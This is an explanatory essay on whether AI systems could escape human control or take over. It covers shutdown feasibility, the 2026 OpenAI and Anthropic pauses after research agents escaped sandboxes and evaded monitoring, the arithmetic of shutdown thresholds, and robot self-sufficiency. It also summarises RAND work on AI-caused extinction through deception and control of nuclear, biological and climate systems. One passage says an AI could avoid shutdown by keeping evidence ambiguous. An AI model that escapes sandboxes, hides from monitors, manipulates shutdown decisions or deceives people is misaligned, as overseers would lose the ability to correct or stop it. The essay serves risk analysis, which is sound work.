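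The sceptic can reply that large models need scarce hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Just holding it in memory would take 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 42 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. If the cards were spread across 42 homes, they would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections, which would make the model very slow.

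Copying the model also takes time. Sending a terabyte takes more than two hours at one gigabit per second, but only 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a speed common inside data centres. How tightly a company restricts outgoing traffic therefore matters a lot. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Scarce hardware protects people less as smaller models improve, because a smaller program can hide on many more computers. The Conficker worm, for example, infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Security companies made it largely harmless by taking control of the web addresses the worm used to receive orders, but hundreds of thousands of machines were still infected six years later.

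Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, make much the same distinction. Although they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, they consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI that is confined to data centres. Data centres have owners, whom a government can contact or take to court. If the AI has spread widely to personal computers, they do not know whether shutting it down is feasible.

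### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies would shut down a dangerous system while they still could, because they would lose the revenue it brings in. They write that companies that saw models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) found reasons to dismiss each case. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions.

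The companies' behaviour that summer is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no figure.

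OpenAI has since adopted a rule for stopping suspicious activity. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

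A response within an hour may be fast enough to stop an agent that is still probing a sandbox, but it would be far too slow for a hijacked car fleet, where most of the deaths would come in the first minute. Anthropic has a faster safeguard for its own tests, a program that looks for escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal tests, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August.

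OpenAI again paused training of its latest models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also suspended internal use of these models, and resumed both training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

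During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and concluded that its agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a difficult way.

So companies will stop expensive work without a government order. But they were stopping models in their own data centres, at a time they chose, and their customers barely noticed. The technology website tbreak pointed out that the August pause stopped training but left the products people pay for running. It also quotes Gina Neff, who heads a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, describing OpenAI's statement as a case for "safety by press release". She questioned whether safeguards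 that companies choose for themselves can work without government supervision. The American government seems unlikely to order a stop soon. Condon quotes President Trump as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Switching off a model that hospitals, banks and grid companies were using would be a harder decision, and no AI company has yet had to make it.

### Machines people cannot do without

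The worry that people might need machines too much to switch them off is more than 150 years old. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller discovers a country that has banned most machinery. A professor there had warned that machines were evolving much faster than people and would end up ruling them. But he also thought people could not simply abolish machines, because if they lost every tool and the knowledge of how to make new ones, they would be "extinct in six weeks".

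The Erewhonians therefore destroyed only the inventions of the previous 271 years. They settled on that number after years of argument over whether washerwomen could keep a certain kind of mangle. Civil wars followed and nearly ruined the country.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, was less worried about whether machines could be switched off. In a 1951 BBC talk, he suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That was easy to imagine then, because few electronic computers existed and nobody's food or water depended on them.

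The best-known modern version appeared in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage predicting that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results would be better. Eventually society would be too complex for humans to run, and people would depend on the machines so much that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only on turning the page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in his reasoning.

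In this account, people keep the machines running out of self-interest, so the machines do not have to seize power or resist being switched off. Each step towards dependence can be sensible. A hospital that replaces paper records with a computer system treats its patients better on most days, but it is more vulnerable when the system fails.

The word "suicide" fits, though, only if people lose nearly all their machines at once, go without them for a long time and have nothing to fall back on. Butler's professor had already noticed that some machines are easier to give up than others.

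### Eight and a half million computers

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike provided a rough, accidental test of this claim. The update made the company's software try to read a 21st item from a list of 20. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Technicians often had to go from one computer to the next, start each in a restricted mode and delete a single file. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

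The damage depended heavily on what people could do without computers. Some Indian airlines wrote boarding passes by hand and kept flying. Many British family doctors lost access to appointments and patient records, and went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. Delta Air Lines had more trouble because it could not work out where its crews were. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at about $500 million. Its large American competitors recovered sooner.

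Hospitals were less able to improvise. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who had been scanning hospital networks over the internet, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they checked. They could not tell how many patients the disruption harmed.

The outage was expensive, but for society as a whole it was nowhere near suicide. Still, it affected few of the world's computers, and most of those were working again within about ten days. It also hit organisations whose older employees remembered how to work on paper. If an AI system had been scheduling the crews and reading the scans for 20 years, there might be nobody left who could take over. A manual fallback depends mostly on people's skills, which fade without practice. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly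 because of concern about attacks on satellite navigation.

### How sure someone must be before switching off

A short calculation shows how dependence affects the decision. Suppose a system may be about to cause a disaster with probability p. Switching it off costs C and avoids a loss of L if the danger is real. The expected loss from leaving it on is p × L, so switching off is worthwhile when:

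p > C/L

The figures below are invented for illustration.

| System | Cost of stopping (C) | Loss avoided (L) | Switch off if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fleet | $5 million | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| AI that controls a power grid | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% |

The grid controller could do 100 times as much damage, yet the person in charge needs to be 20 times as sure before switching it off, because so many people depend on it.

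This greatly changes how much evidence is needed. Suppose the chance that either system has turned hostile is normally one in 1,000, and an alarm goes off that is 20 times as likely to sound in a real emergency as in ordinary operation. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to about 2%. That is enough to justify stopping the taxis but far too little to justify stopping the grid, which would require an alarm about 111 times as likely to sound in a real emergency. An AI trying to avoid shutdown could benefit from this just by keeping the evidence ambiguous, without defending itself.

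Officials would also have to accept that if they switch off the grid whenever the probability reaches 10%, about nine out of ten shutdowns will turn out to have been unnecessary. Few officials would keep their jobs after a second unnecessary shutdown.

A company may have even less reason to act. Suppose it would bear the whole $10 billion cost of a shutdown, but would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion of the damage from a disaster. Its own threshold would then be 100%, because it would have no financial reason to shut the system down before disaster was certain. This is an argument for giving someone outside the company the power to order a shutdown.

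The formula assumes that switching the system off will prevent the disaster. If the chance of that is only 50%, perhaps because copies may exist elsewhere, the threshold for the grid doubles to 20%. The formula is also of little use when L is the permanent loss of human control, because a large enough L makes the threshold almost zero, which would justify a shutdown over the slightest suspicion. And nobody has the record of past cases needed to estimate p.

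### Three last resorts

If an AI had already spread around the world, a government might consider measures that would otherwise be absurd. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. Michael Vermeer, who also led the RAND paper on hijacked robots, assumes that the AI threatens human survival or the continuity of the American government and can function without human maintainers.

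One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar shielding. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

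Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The electromagnetic pulses could also wreck the power grid but not the AI's shielded machines, leaving people less able to fight it. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

The second option is to shut down the global internet, for which he considers three methods:

- Large network operators could withdraw the routes that tell data where to go, much as Egypt's providers did. This would require control of nearly all the biggest operators at the same moment, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
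- The 12 organisations that run the internet's root name servers could switch them off. These servers are the starting point for turning website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the organisations are American, so this is the more practical method, and most lookups would fail after about a day. However, an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the names.
- Workers could physically disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private networks.

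Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it without using the internet themselves.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would track it down and delete it. The hunter would have an advantage, because its makers could run it on whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to run on whatever computers it could steal. But a tightly controlled program might be too restricted to win, and a less restricted one could become a second rogue AI. Vermeer considers such programs more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative.

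He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has already spread worldwide, so prevention matters most. The study is weaker evidence against premise 5 than it may seem, because he deliberately considers only cases where local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, have failed or come too late.

### Preparing to switch off

Most proposals for emergency shutdown therefore focus on the period when an AI is still in a few known places. Barnett and colleagues want governments to locate advanced chips by tracking shipments and inspecting data centres. They judge that both measures, and controls at data centres such as kill switches for chips, could begin without new technology. Neither chips that report their own location nor controls on personal computers exist yet, even as working prototypes.

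They also suggest ways to slow an AI's spread. Cloud companies, online banks and freelancing websites could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an AI to rent computers or pay human helpers. Campaigns could urge the public not to cooperate with rogue systems. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains should have fail-safes so that a fault in one part does not bring down the rest.

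Someone also has to decide quickly what to switch off. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack, because the answer would shape the international response. If the officials mistakenly blamed a foreign government, they could start a conflict with a country whose help they needed to shut down data centres on its territory.

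Many organisations that use AI agents are poorly prepared. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. He argues that companies and countries able to withstand AI failures will keep more of the benefits of AI, and so gain an advantage over those that adopt it fastest.

Such preparation also makes a shutdown easier to justify. Suppose the grid company keeps enough trained staff to run its substations by hand, and practises doing so every year. If that cuts the cost of switching off the AI from $10 billion to $1 billion, the threshold falls from 10% to 1%, and the alarm that was too weak to justify stopping the grid controller would now justify it. The company would have to pay those staff every year for work that, in most years, the AI could do more cheaply.

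## Whether AI systems could keep running without human labour

Premise 6 of the sceptics' argument is that an AI needs human labour to keep running. People mine the raw materials for its chips, make the chips, run the power stations and repair whatever breaks. An AI that killed or disabled these people would therefore destroy itself.

Today's AI systems still need people to repair their hardware. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many were caused by faults in the chips and their memory. Software restarted the training almost every time with little human help, but it could not replace a broken chip.

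Depending on human labour gives an AI a reason to spare people only if it wants to keep running and correctly judges what it needs. It doesn't give the AI a reason to leave people in charge, since miners could dig just as much quartz under its orders.

### From quartz to a working data centre

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them. The population is self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

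Whether an AI meets the definition depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. A model that could run a power station through robots would not qualify if nobody had made the robots, because people would still be running the power stations.

At first, the AI systems might make more copies just by improving their software, so that each copy needed less computing power. Cotra expects these gains to run out. After that, the systems would need more chips, and their robots would have to do roughly the following:

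1. Mine quartz and turn it into silicon. Factories melt purified silicon in crucibles made of exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.
2. Grow the silicon into crystals and slice them into wafers.
3. Print circuits on the wafers with lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced type, and each machine has about 100,000 parts.
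4. Build data centres to hold the chips, and power stations to supply the data centres.
5. Keep everything in repair, including the robots that do the repairs.

Over decades, the systems would also have to replace exhausted mines, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra accepts that today's AI clearly can't do this, but thinks a self-sufficient population of AI systems might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

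Cotra's forecast relies heavily on incentives. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, with regulation and habit delaying them by no more than a couple of years. That is plausible for AI developers, who already automate as much of their research as they can, but less obvious for the thousands of firms that make pumps, cables and industrial gases, which may do only a small part of their business with chipmakers. She answers that general-purpose robots would take over many such jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation together.

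### Medians 40 years apart

Timothy B. Lee argued in 2014 that machines depend on people to maintain them. In 2026 he and Cotra debated the question in *Asterisk* magazine, under the title *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra repeated her forecast of a more than 50% chance that AI will no longer need humans within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

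Lee bases his forecast on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small Starship delivery robots carried lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Similarly, Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

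Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main reason is that their control software is not good enough, while Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, particularly the hands.

A result from the American robot maker Figure supports Cotra. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. If the robots' bodies were the same in both cases, better training alone made them about six times as successful. But the company reported these results itself, and the better model still failed in nearly half of the trials.

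Training data may be the scarcest input for building capable robots. Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety research, cites Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for handling objects are trained with about 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields. Companies could easily afford more computing power, so a shortage of data is the likelier obstacle. Robots gather this data as they work, so progress could speed up once many are in use.

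Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* reports that the best robot hands match or surpass human dexterity but lack human sensitivity. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, points out that people can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so they have no good data for training robots to use touch.

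Other sensors might make up for this, just as radar and laser scanners help self-driving cars do without human eyes. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot has a new hand with touch sensors over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment with bigger knobs.

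### Humanoid robots in paid work

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary. For 2025, they range from about 13,000 worldwide, in WAM's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), to more than 18,000, according to IDC (2026). For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100, Counterpoint Research (2026) more than 22,000, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's claim of more than 40,000 from China alone, though the committee may be counting more types of robot. The three research firms all found that shipments had more than tripled in a year.

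Few of these robots do industrial work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, and another 19% to jobs such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. Factories already use more than four million conventional industrial robots, most of them arms bolted to the floor. A rival firm quoted by WAM puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, but "commercial" could include a robot that greets customers or performs at a shopping centre.

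Demand for humanoid robots is also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that state-owned enterprises placed many of China's orders in 2025, so some purchases may reflect government policy more than the robots' usefulness. A Counterpoint analyst quoted in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (December 2026) described factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

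Companies' published factory results are nevertheless improving quickly. In March 2026, a Xiaomi robot that supplies nuts on a car production line succeeded in 90.2% of attempts. Four months later the rate was 98%, compared with about 99% for people, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). At one attempt every 76 seconds, a robot would make about 379 attempts in an eight-hour shift, and nearly eight would fail. The Xiaomi robot succeeded 90% of the time on two newer tasks, sorting panels and folding empty containers.

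Setting up a robot for a new job takes time. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AgiBot took about four months to get its first product-sorting workstation running, but only one to two weeks to copy it. UBTech, another Chinese maker, admits that its Walker S2 is only 30–50% as productive as a person. Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, adds that a human has to change the robot's hands between tasks. If all 4,000 industrial robots were about that productive, they would do the work of 1,200 to 2,000 people working the same hours.

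### Breakdowns and doublings

Lee's strongest objection concerns repairs. A human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger, but if a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week, somebody has to replace it.

The best published evidence of endurance comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a Figure robot worked there for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded 90,000 metal parts. The robot did a single task in an area that people had prepared and supervised. Xiaomi has not published how often its robot needs servicing, and the average time between failures does not seem to be public for any humanoid.

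A rough calculation shows why this matters. A population of robots can maintain itself only if each robot, during its working life, does enough work to produce at least one replacement:

replacements per robot = working life in hours ÷ hours of robot labour needed to make one robot

Suppose making a robot takes 2,000 hours of human labour, including mining the materials and making the parts. Robots that are 40% as productive as people would need 5,000 hours. If each robot lasted 1,250 hours, it would produce a quarter of a replacement, and there would soon be none left. If each worked 20 hours a day for five years, it would produce about seven replacements. The robots would also have to maintain the power stations and chip factories, so a working life just long enough to build one replacement would be too short.

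PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a measure of robots' useful work that AgiBot proposed in October 2026. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work without human help and by their output relative to a standard for the task. If makers reported it honestly, it would be a much better guide to self-sufficiency than shipment figures, which also include robots that dance at theme parks.

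Cotra asked Lee whether people should extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. Counterpoint Research expects robot shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. If shipments doubled every year from 50,000, they would total about 100 million by the end of 2036, just after Cotra's ten years end. IDC forecasts slower growth, with shipments of about 510,000 in 2030, compared with 800,000 under annual doubling.

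Lee agrees that production costs fall predictably once manufacturing is under way. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. But he does not think today's humanoids are that prototype, so in his view that period has not yet begun.

He also expects specialised machines to remain cheaper. A fixed robot arm may do 99% of a job if a person brings it the parts, so a company has little reason to buy a walking robot for the last 1%. On this view, automation could advance rapidly for decades without making people unnecessary.

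### What the textbooks leave out

People who run complicated machines often know things that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings prevent which faults.

Something similar happened on a much smaller scale in the 2000s, when the United States wanted to refurbish old nuclear warheads and needed a secret material code-named Fogbank. The government had kept few records of how to make it, and most of the people who knew had retired or left. Engineers spent years trying to reproduce the material before they discovered that the original process had relied on an impurity that modern cleaning methods removed. They did succeed, but a chip factory depends on many such details.

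Cotra has two replies. AI systems may learn the unwritten knowledge before any takeover, because companies would profit from training them to do these jobs. Or they may become good enough at learning that they can do the jobs badly at first and improve by trial and error, as the Fogbank engineers did.

Lee doubts the first reply because he expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work. The remaining workers mostly deal with unexpected faults, which are the hardest cases to learn from examples. Cotra's second reply is stronger if AI systems have time to experiment, but they would have little if their existing chips were failing and everyone who knew how to make new ones was dead.

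### Taking over while people do the work

An AI that depended on human labour could still take over if it kept enough people working. Coefficient Giving credits Cotra with the view that a durable takeover requires self-sufficiency, but her January essay is more cautious. In it, she ties self-sufficiency to killing everyone, and says AI systems might plausibly keep firm control of the world while people still did key physical jobs. Premise 6 is therefore a much better argument against extinction than against takeover.

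Around 1900, about 1,000 senior officials, nearly all British, ran the civil administration of colonial India, which had almost 300 million people. They depended on Indian soldiers, police, clerks and railway workers. Mohandas Gandhi later built mass campaigns on the idea that British rule would fail if Indians stopped cooperating, but British rule lasted until 1947. Rulers can evidently stay in power for generations while depending on their subjects' labour. However, like von Wendt's dictator, the British already had an army and an established government.

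Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which is about economic growth rather than conquest, divides the automation of physical work into three stages. First, AI could direct human workers on a large scale. Robots could then build more robots, and finally very small machines could build almost anything.

In the first stage, manual workers carry cameras and microphones, perhaps just their phones. AI systems watch what they do, tell them how to do it better and coordinate large projects. Warehouse workers have taken instructions from a computer voice through headsets for decades, so the basic arrangement is familiar. Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three effects:

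- AI advice brings average workers close to the best ones, which doubles output.
- Better planning brings average firms close to the best ones, which triples it.
- Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into manual work, which doubles it again.

Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and its estimate is probably too high. The best firms may do well partly because they employ the best workers, in which case the calculation counts some of the gain twice. Doubling the number of builders also does little without more cranes, cement and steel. But even a much smaller increase would give companies a strong reason to let AI direct their staff, and they could do so before good robots exist.

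For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the number of robots might double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. One of its methods assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 and does six times the work of an employee paid $40,000 a year, because it works day and night (three times an employee's hours) and is twice as productive as an average person. It would pay for itself in five months, excluding the cost of new factories. At 40% of human productivity, in the middle of UBTech's range, it would take about 25 months (100,000 ÷ (40,000 × 3 × 0.4) ≈ 2.1 years).

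Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need to keep. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She thinks millions of robots could plausibly do nearly everything eventually, with only thousands of people helping. Lee thinks the number of people would stay far higher, perhaps in the tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if a chip needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the robot gets stuck.

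Invented numbers illustrate his point. If 30 million people supported AI systems and robots took over 99.9% of their work, only 30,000 people would be needed for the rest. But if the remaining work were spread over 100,000 mines, substations and factories that each needed one person nearby, 100,000 people would have to stay. This is still far fewer than tens of millions, so Lee's figure holds only if robots also leave many more jobs undone.

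The number of human workers an AI needs matters because it might find or coerce a few thousand helpers, while tens of millions of people could bring it down by refusing to work. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would not put up with it. So even if robots develop as slowly as he expects, protection against a takeover would depend in the meantime on people refusing to obey.

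### Killing everyone without nanotechnology

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin responds to a view he attributes to Yudkowsky, in which a superintelligent AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. Such machines would let the AI prepare in secret, kill everyone at once and do without human workers afterwards. Many people dismiss the danger because they consider both superintelligence and nanotechnology unlikely.

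Turchin therefore assumes that neither is possible and looks for another route. In his scenario, an AI first gains power in one country while human politicians remain its public face. It then has robots build more robots until it has an economy that needs no people. It attacks the rest of humanity only after that, using biological and nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

An AI could kill everybody without first building robots, he notes, but it would then stop working too. It could also rule without robots by enslaving people. It needs an independent robotic economy only if it wants to outlive humanity, a condition that RAND's study of extinction also sets.

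The second step is the least convincing. Turchin thinks building the robotic economy might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, but he also says it would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. Even if the AI started with a million capable robots and doubled them every year, as Forethought estimates, it would need nearly seven years to reach 100 million. Other countries would have all that time to notice the mines, power stations and shipments of equipment. Turchin admits that hiding them could be difficult and that the AI would be most vulnerable during this step.

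### Machines the size of bacteria

In theory, AI systems could become self-sufficient without this long and visible build-up by using tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra considers this a separate path, in which superintelligent systems direct people and robots in laboratories until they produce such machines. She finds it hard to give this path a very low probability, and she and Lee disagree about how quickly AI could make the discovery.

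Living things show that small machines can copy themselves quickly. Forethought notes that populations of some bacteria double within hours, and that populations of fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days. It treats days or weeks as the shortest time in which an industrial economy could double. But bacteria only make more bacteria, while tiny machines would have to build or repair computers to keep an AI running.

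Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made the best-known technical objection to molecular manufacturing in a dispute with Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea. He argued that a tiny robot arm could not pick up atoms and place them one by one, because its fingers would be made of atoms too and so would be too thick to work in such a small space, and because the atoms it was moving would stick to them.

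Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and cells already do something like this when they build proteins. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

Nobody has built a machine that settles the dispute. A 2006 report by the American National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of products of such manufacturing. Biologists have since designed many new proteins, with much help from AI, but designing a whole organism is much harder. In 2016 Craig Venter's team made a bacterium with only 473 genes by removing what it could from an existing genome, but the team did not know what 149 of those genes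 did.

A superintelligent AI might work out much of what biologists do not know. Lee accepts that enough capable AI would probably find some new technology of this kind, but he thinks developing it could take decades. The AI would also have to test its designs in laboratories, where people now do most of the work, and a failed early design could alert them.

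## How catastrophic-risk studies weigh physical control

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity, including control of key physical systems and the ability to run without human workers. Other studies and laws set a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, and some of those thresholds can be met without any machine moving.

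Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

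### Warheads, germs and greenhouse gases

The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which people commonly regard as threats to human existence. Vermeer does not discuss hijacked cars or aircraft in the article. They would fall far short of causing extinction. If each of the world's roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles killed one person, more than six billion people would survive.

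The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched all of them, the team expects some people would survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. But in 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

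The team considers a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected. But communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach those communities too to cause extinction.

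The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND team imagined an AI using drones to spread a virus. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now relies on would almost certainly shut down, so the AI might stop working before it reached the last survivors. The team could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

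The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable reports that the team accepted this as an extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

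The task is harder than the comparison with plastic suggests. Sulphur hexafluoride, which insulates high-voltage circuit breakers, traps roughly 24,000 times as much heat over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The world releases only about 9,000 tonnes of it a year, so 300 million tonnes would equal more than 30,000 years of emissions at that rate.

Scientists also detect much smaller quantities. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas once common in foam insulation. A year later, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. An AI could avoid detection by storing its gas until it had enough, but then it would have to hide the factories and an enormous number of tanks.

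An attacker might also combine methods. For example, a pathogen would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where survivors had gathered.

In all three scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had four capabilities:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launch systems or chemical plants
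- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

The last three capabilities are close to what sceptics think an AI could not get: enough machines, enough helpers and independence from human labour. The study therefore supports their view that physical control is necessary, at least for extinction. But Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

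### Who decides to launch

The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but a nuclear war that humanity survived would still be among the worst things an AI could bring about. The Sociable lists three ways the team thought AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI could deceive those authorized to launch, through political messages or false technical data. Or, if safeguards had weakened, it could take control of nuclear systems without permission, most likely through their computer connections.

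Taking direct control of nuclear weapons looks hardest at present. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, missile crews check the order against secret codes, and two officers must act together to launch. Some of the equipment has also been too old to hack easily from a distance. Steckler notes that the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command and control until 2019. Newer equipment may be easier to hack remotely.

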